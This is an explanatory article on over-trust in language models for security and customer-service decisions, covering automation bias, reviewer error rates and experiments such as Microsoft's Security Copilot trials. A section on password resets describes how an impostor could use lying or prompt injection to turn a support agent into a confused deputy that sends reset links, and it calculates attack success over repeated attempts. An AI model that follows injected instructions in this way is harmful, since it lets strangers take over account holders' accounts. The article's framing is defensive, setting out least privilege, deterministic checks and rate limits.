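# Over-trust in language models for security-critical and customer-facing decisions

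## What over-trust is and which decisions it affects

Over-trust in a language model is trust that exceeds the model's reliability for a given task. It affects decisions when people or organisations act on the model's output, or let the model act, because of that trust. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to what a person types. Companies use language models to answer customers' questions and to advise employees, for example on suspicious emails. Increasingly, they also let models take actions, such as issuing a refund or sending a password reset link. A wrong output in these settings can cost a customer money or give a stranger access to an account.

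The operator is the organisation that deploys a model in its own product or workflow, such as a bank with a support chatbot or an employer whose staff have an AI assistant. Operators often rent the model from the developer that trained it and add their own written instructions. The user is the person who converses with the model, and may be a customer, an employee or an impostor. It is often impossible to tell which from the conversation alone.

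The person who bears the consequences may be someone outside the conversation. If a stranger asks a bank's chatbot to reset the password on another person's account, the account's owner stands to lose, but she does not see the exchange and cannot contradict anything in it. Banks had the same problem long before chatbots, which is why their clerks ask callers for proof of identity before discussing an account.

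### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something because one expects it to perform well, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a model's output. The two often occur together, but not always, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance. An employee at the end of a long shift may doubt the model but follow its advice because checking would take twenty minutes. A colleague may think highly of the same model and still call the IT department to check its advice because company rules require it.

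*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect outputs or by inappropriately delegating decisions. Delegation matters for organisations because a company can overrely on a model by handing it decisions that it cannot make reliably, even if the first thousand happen to turn out well.

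In a common case, an employee receives an email that might be phishing, a fraudulent message that imitates a legitimate sender to obtain a password or payment, and asks a language model about it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, uses this example in its public guidance on overreliance. In its version, the model wrongly answers that the email looks safe, and the user clicks the link. The table lists the four possible outcomes when the email is phishing.

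| | The employee accepts the answer | The employee rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is right ("phishing") | Appropriate reliance: the employee reports the email | Underreliance: the employee clicks the link despite the warning |
| The model's answer is wrong ("safe") | Overreliance: the employee clicks the link | Appropriate rejection: the employee reports the email anyway |

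The model can also label a genuine invoice as phishing. An employee who accepts that answer also overrelies on the model, though the usual result is a late payment rather than a stolen password.

Experimenters measure overreliance by counting how often people accept a model's wrong answers, and underreliance by counting how often they reject its right ones. Both measures require knowing which answers were right. Without that information, the overall acceptance rate is of little use. An employee who accepts every answer gets the mistakes along with the correct answers, while one who rejects every answer avoids the mistakes but loses the correct answers.

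Over-trust is defined relative to a model's reliability, which also depends on the questions people ask it. In a hypothetical example, a model detects 90% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. In an ordinary inbox of 1,000 emails, 20 of them phishing, the model labels 884 emails safe, and 2 of those are phishing, or about one in 440. Employees, however, ask about the emails that look odd. If half of 100 such emails are phishing, the model labels 50 safe, and 5 of those are phishing, or one in ten. Both calculations use the same error rates, but the model would probably do worse on odd-looking emails, which are harder to judge. An employee who bases her confidence on the ordinary inbox will therefore over-trust the model on the emails she asks about.

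### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists studied excessive reliance on machines for decades before language models existed, at first mostly among pilots. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information or one's own checking. This bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is following wrong advice. For example, a model labels a phishing email safe and an employee clicks a link in it, although she could have noticed a spelling mistake in the sender's address. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an assistant that marks dangerous messages leaves a phishing email unmarked, and the employee opens it without a second look.

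The table above covers only commission errors. Omission errors are harder to study and to notice at work because they leave no wrong statement to point to later. Researchers link omission errors mainly to attention that fades during monitoring, and commission errors to a failure to weigh the advice against other evidence. Getting employees to read the model's answers more critically may therefore do nothing for the emails on which the model gave no answer.

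People who show algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, often after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the phishing example, the averse employee ignores a correct warning because the assistant once flagged a harmless newsletter. Older terms for the two failures are misuse, which means relying on automation too much, and disuse, which means relying on it too little. Trying to cure over-trust by making people suspicious of every answer replaces errors of accepting wrong answers with errors of rejecting correct ones. Some experiments have found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, and others have found the reverse. The task and the person's experience with the system both affect the preference.

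### Customers, employees and operators

Over-trust takes three forms in business settings, which differ in who relies on the model and who could still catch a mistake. A customer may act on a model's answer, an employee may accept its recommendation, or an operator may give it authority to act.

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable and then buys it relies directly on the answer. She usually has little way to check it, because the airline wrote the rule and the chatbot answers on the airline's behalf. Her trust in the model is largely trust in the company. The airline could check the answers against its own policy, but it seldom sees a conversation before the customer has acted on it.

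Many customers now put such questions to a model the company does not run. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. When they had a service problem, they were about three times more likely to use a third-party generative AI tool than the company's own chatbot. Use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. Among customers who used generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task on their behalf. If an outside model misstates an airline's refund rules, the airline cannot correct the model and may never learn that a customer was misinformed.

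Employees are in a different position because they often have the training and access to check a recommendation before acting on it. This applies to the phishing example and to much of the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts sort through large numbers of automated alerts and decide which to investigate. A model can summarise an alert and recommend closing it. If the analyst agrees but the attack was real, the attacker keeps their access.

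AI is already common in security operations centres (SOCs). Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports on an annual survey of security staff that received 444 responses. AI or machine learning was a defined part of SOC operations for 36% of respondents, and another 43% used such tools outside any defined workflow, which gives the report's headline figure of 79%. The question covered all machine learning, including older software that detects unusual network traffic, so the share using language models can be no higher than that. Crowley sees the main danger in confident output "that no one has the expertise to challenge". This is his judgement as an experienced practitioner; the survey did not measure how often analysts accepted wrong output.

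When an operator gives a model authority to act, the model can issue a refund or change a customer record without a person reviewing the decision. The right-hand column of the table of four outcomes then no longer applies, because nobody is there to reject a wrong answer. The reliance happens earlier, when the operator connects the model to its systems and in effect accepts every output in advance. This also gives an attacker as many attempts as the operator allows. An employee deceived by one email may be wary of the next, but a model with fixed instructions responds to the hundredth attempt much as it did to the first, unless the operator has added a way to detect such attempts.

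Deloitte Digital (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on customer service, surveyed contact centre leaders in late 2025 and early 2026 and reports that 35% of contact centres already use "agentic AI", meaning models that take actions. Such figures depend heavily on what respondents count as AI. Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who reported using AI in customer service fell from about 95% to 54% within a year. The consultancy attributes the drop to a stricter idea of what counts as AI, not to reduced use. The 35% figure is best read as evidence that agentic AI is no longer rare in contact centres.

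### What happens in a password reset

Security terminology applies once a language model has authority to act. For example, a user tells an online shop's support chat assistant, which is a language model, that she has lost access to her account and asks it to send a password reset link to a new email address.

The shop first needs to know whether this person is the account holder. Authentication means establishing that someone is who they claim to be. Good evidence comes from things an impostor is unlikely to control, such as a code the shop sends to the phone number on file. A plausible story in the chat is weak evidence, and so are a name and date of birth, which a stranger can often find out.

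The next step is authorisation, which means deciding whether an identified person may do what they ask. A request can be refused even when the person's identity is certain. On a company account, an employee who has proved her identity can reset her own password but not the administrator's. The shop might also make account holders wait before changing their email address, so that it can send a warning to the old address first.

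The model only produces text, so it needs a tool to send the link. A tool is a function of another computer system that the model can call. When the model writes a request to the reset function for a given account and email address, the surrounding software runs the function, which sends the link. A language model that can take actions through tools in this way is an agent. Unless programmers built a check into the reset function, it sends a link for whichever account and address it receives.

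An impostor can exploit this arrangement by lying about who they are, which works when authentication fails. They can also use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The injected text can appear in the chat or in a document or web page that the model processes during the conversation. Prompt injection is possible because the model receives both the operator's instructions and everyone else's words as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

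Either way, the assistant becomes what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that has more privileges than its requester and is led to use them on the requester's behalf. The impostor cannot send reset links himself, but the assistant can send them for every account in the shop, and he gets it to do so by talking to it. Attackers also targeted account recovery in the Instagram breach of 2026.

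Least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs, limits what a confused deputy can do. The shop can replace the general reset function with one that accepts no email address and sends the link only to the address on file. An impostor who completely deceives the model can then only trigger an unexpected email to the true owner. The shop can also put a deterministic check in front of the tool. This check is ordinary program code that gives the same result for the same input, whatever the user has written in the conversation. It might require, for example, that the user entered the code from the registered phone within the last ten minutes.

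These restrictions lock out some honest customers. Someone who has lost both her old email account and her old phone cannot pass the check or use a link sent to the address on file. She needs an exception, and either a person or the model has to decide whether to grant it. Having staff examine identity documents is slower and more expensive than using an assistant that is already talking to her. The operator is most tempted to leave the decision to the model in these cases, where the usual evidence of identity is missing and an impostor would tell the same story.

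## Why fluent answers attract more reliance than they deserve

People check any machine less once it has worked well for a while. Language models also produce text that reads as though a competent person wrote it, even when it is wrong, and checking that text often takes longer than accepting it.

### Attention and lost skill

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who work with automated aids. In its model, automation bias and complacency both depend on how people allocate attention. Complacency here means monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable.

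A worker with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them. If a machine handles one task and usually gets it right, she turns to the tasks that still depend on her. She checks the evidence behind the machine's output less often, or looks at it without taking it in. This leads to both omission and commission errors. On most days nothing goes wrong, so she concludes that checking less does no harm.

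People become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. In a 2005 simulator experiment, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually. Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice does not prevent it. Complacency falls sharply when a machine's reliability varies over time, so a long run of steady performance seems to increase the risk.

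These findings are well established for alarms, autopilots and similar aids, but extending them to language models is an inference. The inference is strong for a SOC analyst with a long queue of alerts, whose situation resembles the controllers', and weaker for a customer who asks a chatbot one question while doing nothing else.

When designers automate an industrial plant, they give the machine the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch it and take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement takes away the practice people need for both jobs.

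Manual skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also need to see the results of their own actions to learn how a plant behaves. Someone who has monitored a control system for five years may therefore be a beginner at operating it manually. They also have to take over when the plant is probably behaving unusually, because that is when it needs manual intervention. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual workers, which later generations would not have.

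Even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Rarity alone also makes a problem harder to spot. In a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common. A filter that removes most phishing emails may therefore leave employees worse at catching the rest.

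Bainbridge also saw a problem that more attention could not solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff have no good basis for judging those decisions. She wrote that the person who monitors the computer has "an impossible task". She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene in them.

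The same could happen in a security operations centre. If a model closes all the simple alerts, new analysts never learn on them but must still recognise the model's mistakes on hard ones. Experiments support the limit on vigilance, and few people would dispute that unused skills decay, but the claim that language models are already weakening security analysts in this way is conjecture.

### What language models add

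A person who knows nothing about firewalls would struggle to write a clear page about them, so readers reasonably take fluent, specific writing as a sign of competence. Fluency is a weaker sign in language models because they write equally well about things they get wrong. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), which concerns scientific papers, argues that generating text produces plausibility, but only checking can establish reliability.

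Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but a language model's wrong answer usually has the same grammar, layout and tone as a right one. An employee who asks about a suspicious email, for example, gets a tidy paragraph whether the answer is right or wrong.

Tone is a poor guide to accuracy even when the model states its confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in each answer. About 15% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, the best of the three, were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and the Llama models were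 about equally accurate in every tone. Newer models may do better, and exam questions differ from customers' questions, so these percentages should not be applied to current products.

Models seldom express confidence unless prompted, but earlier experiments that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. A customer can therefore come to rely on a chatbot that writes "The ticket is refundable" without adding that it is certain. Hedges reduce reliance, though bilingual participants were more likely to ignore them in Japanese, where speakers hedge routinely. One hypothesis for the models' tone is that developers train them on human ratings and raters prefer answers that sound certain, but this is less well established than the tone's effect on readers.

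Visual polish may have a similar effect. *VArify* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) over-trusted wrong model output that came with helpful-looking visualisations. An answer that seems complete can also discourage checking. A participant in the experiment behind *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) skipped verification because the AI tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. That is a single remark, but experiments by Steyvers and colleagues have measured a more general gap between how accurate people think a model's answers are and how accurate they are.

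Checking an answer also takes more work than accepting it. An employee can read "this email looks safe" in two seconds, but to check it she has to examine the sender's address, find out where the link leads and perhaps call the supposed sender. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier" when a model answers without giving sources, because the user has nothing to check the answer against. Even when the model gives sources, the user has to read them to find out whether it has misrepresented them. If 200 employees receive the same wrong answer about a company rule, each of them has to discover the mistake separately.

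People save effort by checking some answers and accepting others. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with models' false statements, found that 38% of participants said they always verified output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. These self-reports may overstate how much people check. One participant verified answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. Someone who follows this rule will catch a garbled answer but miss a fluent mistake. Another participant considered the consequences of an error, their own knowledge of the subject and how illogical the answer seemed. This approach is better because it can lead someone to check an answer that reads well.

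Users also seldom learn of the errors they accept. An employee whose password is stolen may never connect the theft to an email that a model classified as safe three weeks earlier. An analyst who closes a real alert on a model's advice won't learn of the mistake unless the attack is discovered some other way. For example, if an employee asks a model 200 questions and notices only 2 of its 10 wrong answers (these numbers are invented), the model is 95% accurate but appears to her to be 99% accurate. With older automation, trust drops after a visible failure and recovers slowly, but a failure that nobody notices can't cause that drop. This effect follows from how errors come to light, but no workplace measurement cited here establishes its size.

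In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) proposes that a model's output also narrows what a reviewer thinks to look for. He writes about safety engineers, who list the ways a machine could cause harm. He argues that an engineer who starts from an AI-generated list tends to think within its categories and spends most of her effort verifying its entries. She also doubts herself when she finds a hazard that the list omits, and her managers shorten the schedule because the first draft took minutes. In his model, these four effects multiply. If each left her with 80% of her ability to find missing hazards, she would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

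The same thing could happen to an analyst who reads a model's summary of an alert. She confirms that every sentence is true and closes the alert, but the summary left out a login from an unfamiliar country. However, Siddique's model remains conjecture. He estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on verification, but neither that figure nor the multiplication is based on measurements of reviewers at work.

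### When skipping the check is rational

Leaving an answer unchecked is sometimes reasonable. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide, not always consciously, whether to check an AI's output by weighing the effort against how much a right answer matters to them. If so, overreliance should fall when checking gets easier or a right answer matters more.

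The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when the AI's explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance on hard mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, but made no difference on easy ones. Because the researchers changed effort and reward directly, the studies are good evidence that both affect reliance. They are weaker evidence about language models at work, because a maze has one correct exit that anyone can confirm by tracing the path.

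If people respond to costs, they may sometimes be right to skip the check. Checking is worthwhile when

cost of the check < P(model wrong) × P(check finds the error) × loss from the error.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and a check that always finds the error costs $5 of an employee's time. If a wrong answer about which form to use costs $50 to fix, the check saves 50 cents on average, so the employee should skip it. If a wrong password reset costs $5,000, the check saves $50 on average and is clearly worthwhile.

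*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that have to decide whether to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of its 74 scenarios. In 17 scenarios, neither of the available tests would have reduced later losses even if it had been free. These results show that always checking can be wasteful, but because the researchers constructed the scenarios, the proportion does not indicate how often employees should skip checks. The effort of checking also matters for people who use language models. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a model saves them time only if prompting, verifying and repairing take less time than the work it replaces.

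The argument assumes that the person knows how often the model is wrong. The employee in the earlier example has seen 1% of answers fail, but the true rate is 5%. A check costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $200, so she expects a check to save $2 on average and skips it. It would actually save $10, so she should have checked. Skipping checks also means she doesn't see the errors that would correct her estimate. A company can avoid this by checking a random sample of answers, including ones that look fine, even when each check costs more than it saves that day.

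The person who has to do the check may also not be the one who bears the loss if it is skipped. A support employee whose manager counts resolved requests per hour benefits from approving a reset quickly, even if the request came from an impostor and the account's owner is harmed. Skipping the check is then rational for the employee but harmful overall. An operator that gives the decision to a model has the same incentive to skip checks if customers absorb most of the losses.

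The calculation also fails against an attacker, because the 1% error rate is an average over ordinary requests, while an impostor looks for requests that the model gets wrong. The chance of an error on the request he finally sends may be far higher than 1%.

### How many errors pass a reviewer

Operators often put a person between the model and its consequences, for instance by having an employee approve each reset that the model recommends. Harm then requires the model to make an error and the reviewer to accept it:

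P(harm passes) = P(model wrong) × P(reviewer accepts | model wrong).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. The table compares two models, again with invented numbers. It assumes the reviewer has become less attentive with the better model because she rarely sees it fail.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 5% | 1% |
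| Share of wrong answers the reviewer accepts | 60% | 95% |
| Harm that passes on ordinary requests | 3% | 0.95% |
| Harm that passes if an attacker can make the model err at will | 60% | 95% |

On ordinary requests, the better model is safer even with the inattentive reviewer. If she accepted every error, only 1% of answers would cause harm. But complacency can cancel a small improvement. If the error rate fell from 5% to 4% while the reviewer accepted 80% of errors instead of 60%, the share of answers causing harm would rise from 3% to 3.2%.

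Under attack, the first factor becomes 100% and the reviewer is the only remaining defence. She stops 40% of attacks on the weaker model but only 5% of attacks on the better one. With the numbers in the table, the weaker model is therefore safer overall once attacks exceed about 5.5% of requests. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to about 0.6%.

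The comparison holds only if the attacker can make both models err at will, and a better model may be harder to deceive. If an attack always works on the weaker model, the better model is the stronger defence as long as the attack works on it less than about 63% of the time (60% divided by 95%). An operator therefore needs to know how each model performs under attack, which its accuracy on ordinary requests does not show.

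The claim that the reviewer grows less attentive also needs evidence. Experiments with older automation suggest that attention does fall, but the rise from 60% to 95% is made up. Usage records show that people approve most actions AI agents propose, but that could be because most of the proposals were good.

### Repeated attempts

An impostor who fails can usually try again. Suppose testers report that a support model resists 80% of attempts to obtain a reset link for someone else's account. If attempts are independent, ten in a row all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

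| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |

An operator can't learn much from an average success rate without also knowing how many attempts an attacker can make, because one success is enough to take over an account, even after nine refusals.

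The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The actual success rate may be lower or higher than the formula predicts. If one approach always works on a fifth of the models in use and never on the rest, repeating it ten times against the same model still succeeds only 20% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than predicted. A reviewer who notices ten similar requests in an hour may become suspicious and stop them all, but ten reviewers who each see one request can't see the pattern.

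People are also more likely to be fooled at least once when attempts are repeated. Cyentia's *Elevating Human Attack Surface Management* reports that, in data from a security company's platform for 2018 to 2020, only 6% of phishing simulations ended in a click, but almost 40% of users eventually clicked. Eight independent simulations at 6% each would produce about that share. Independence is only an approximation here too, because some people click much more readily than others.

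A rate limit reduces n by capping the number of attempts in a given period. If the shop allows three reset attempts per account and then requires the customer to visit a branch, an attacker with a 20% chance per attempt succeeds 49% of the time, compared with 89% with ten attempts. This is still far too often for an account with money in it. If the limit resets every day, a patient attacker can make ten attempts in four days. Keeping the risk below 5% over ten attempts would require a chance per attempt of about 0.5% or less.

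A limit on attempts per account also does little against an impostor who does not care whose account he gets. If he tries each of 1,000 accounts once and succeeds 20% of the time, he can expect about 200 successes without reaching the limit. The shop would have to count attempts across accounts as well, which is difficult if he uses many devices and internet connections.

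## Experiments with people who decide on a model's advice

The calculations above used invented rates for how often people accept wrong answers. To measure the real rates, researchers need advice they know to be right or wrong. They also need a comparison group that works without the advice, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. Many experiments lack one or the other.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

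In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge language models' answers to exam and trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

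When the models explained their answers in their usual way, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about their likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey to readers.

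Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from the true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. The gap would probably be a different size in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such questions. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants failed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

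In a further experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at spotting the wrong ones. Their score for this was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. If customers react the same way, a support chatbot that explains a refund rule in three paragraphs will seem more reliable than one that states it in a sentence, whether or not it has the rule right.

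Participants who saw exam questions also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Following the model was therefore sensible for people who knew little about the subject, but they misjudged how sure to be. The experiment doesn't show how people behave when they can look something up or stand to lose money, and newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these.

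### Users who test a chatbot themselves

Users trusted a chatbot more after trying and failing to provoke it into a fault, according to *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland news story about research by Jan Tolsdorf and colleagues. The study covered 254 users and 551 open-ended conversations. Many participants treated a few trick questions as an audit and took the absence of an obvious failure as proof of reliability.

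A user can reasonably trust a chatbot more after it passes a test, but how much more depends on how good the test is. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and her trick questions would expose an unreliable one 20% of the time. If the chatbot passes, the probability that it is reliable rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. Questions that exposed an unreliable chatbot 90% of the time would raise it to 91%. Tolsdorf thinks ordinary users lack effective ways to probe a model. They tended to look for glaring problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for something illegal, but a chatbot without these problems may still misstate a refund policy.

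Users' trust in the chatbot rose whether or not they noticed a problem. The increase is harder to justify among those who did, but they were not necessarily wrong, since a user who expected ten faults and found one could reasonably trust the chatbot more than before. The University of Maryland story does not report the size of the increase, and the study concerned trust rather than reliance.

### Correcting a machine's suggestions

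Reviewing a machine's work is closer to what many employees do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating the types of error that language models make on this task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

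Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. These rates come from very few tables, but the pattern is plausible for security work too. An analyst can see at a glance that a summary names the wrong server, but needs to know how the company's network operates to see that a harmless-looking connection should not exist.

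The researchers required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, as one would expect if people weigh the effort of checking. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% in the other group). An operator that makes employees fill in a form to override a model, but not to accept its recommendation, may discourage overrides in the same way.

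A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, although money had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no more careful with the next seven tables than those whose first three were all correct, though ten tables may be too few to produce the complacency that develops over a long shift.

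In an earlier survey, 1,230 of the participants had said how they felt about AI. Those who viewed it favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall than the sceptics. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better reviewers. The task also favoured suspicion, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. To use invented rates, suppose a suspicious reviewer rejects 80% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while a trusting reviewer rejects 60% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. With this experiment's share of wrong suggestions, the suspicious reviewer would score 76% and the trusting one 73%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the suspicious reviewer would score 71% and the trusting one 89%. An employer who recruited sceptics to review a fairly accurate model would catch more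 of its errors but also reject many more of its correct suggestions.

Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so their experiment shows which errors people miss, but not how many of those errors they would have made anyway.

Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, compared advice from a chatbot with the same advice from a person. Forty-eight French speakers used a messaging service to answer 20 questions about wilderness survival. Half dealt with a supposed chatbot and half with a supposed researcher, but in both cases an experimenter wrote or sent the messages, following the same script. On some questions the assistant contradicted the participant's answer, whether right or wrong, and offered a chance to change it. Participants followed the chatbot's advice 64% of the time and the person's 31% of the time.

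Participants who thought they were talking to a person sent 75 messages justifying an answer and 61 expressing doubt, compared with 4 and 15 among those who thought they were talking to a chatbot. Some of the gap in compliance may therefore come from wanting to defend one's opinion to another person rather than from trusting machines more. The chatbot also replied faster, within about two seconds compared with about twelve for the person. The study had only 48 participants and used a simulated chatbot from 2023, so the result is a reason to take the question seriously but not an estimate of how customers treat a current support assistant.

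### Code written with AI assistants

Insecure code can expose customers' data long after someone has accepted it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had people solve security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. These results suggest that the assistant weakened both the code and the programmers' judgement of it.

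Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C code with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), which tested GitHub's coding assistant, 17 participants submitted working solutions to both programming problems. Eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it. The average security scores were 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without. Individual scores varied too widely for a sample of 17 to reveal a modest difference in either direction, and one problem seems to have been harder than the other.

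*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports on 44 professional developers who programmed with security APIs (ready-made functions for sensitive jobs such as encryption), both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks, but no developer produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only a few mentioned it to Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

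Nobody reached full security in either condition, so that measure cannot show whether Copilot improved or worsened security. Developers can also misjudge the security of code they wrote entirely by themselves, so the older result should not be read as showing that assistants are the only source of misplaced confidence. The average effect of assistants on security is still uncertain, and the 2022 study is weak evidence about the size of the effect today because it used a model several generations old.

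### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

The most detailed evidence of benefits in security work comes from Microsoft, which sells the products it tested. Security Copilot is a language model assistant that summarises security incidents, explains suspicious scripts and suggests responses. The trials, which Microsoft credits to its Office of the Chief Economist, were randomised, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the tool's effect in the test. However, a vendor still chooses which tasks to test and which results to measure.

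In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had 147 security professionals and 149 novices investigate a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud. Half of the participants had Copilot. Professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on multiple-choice questions, 7% higher than the 9.07 scored by those without it. Nearly all of the gain came from questions about the attacker's scripts. Professionals with Copilot also needed about 23% less time than those without it would have needed to reach the same accuracy. However, they took longer on the questions about how to respond, possibly because Copilot was slow to open.

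Novices gained more from Copilot than the professionals did. They scored 9.67 with it, almost as high as the professionals, and 7.15 without it. This result matters to companies that are short of experienced analysts.

Participants also wrote a summary of the incident, and a language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained. Professionals included 6.95 facts with Copilot and 4.67 without it, while novices included 10.6 with it and 5.9 without it. However, the grading model was not instructed to look for unsupported claims, and participants could paste in Copilot's own summary. If that summary had mentioned a login that never happened, someone who pasted it would have lost no points on this measure. The higher scores could reflect either careful use of a good summary or copying without reading. Novices with Copilot included more facts than professionals with Copilot, perhaps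 because they copied more of its text.

Two later trials recruited freelancers through an online marketplace. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) had 181 people investigate failed sign-ins and problems with company devices. The benefit depended heavily on the task. On open-ended questions, people with Copilot reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts as people without it. On multiple-choice questions about the effects of a device policy, they answered 2.01 out of 4 correctly, compared with 1.80 without Copilot. That difference was not statistically significant, and the people with Copilot took longer. A quarter of the comparison group used another AI tool, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had.

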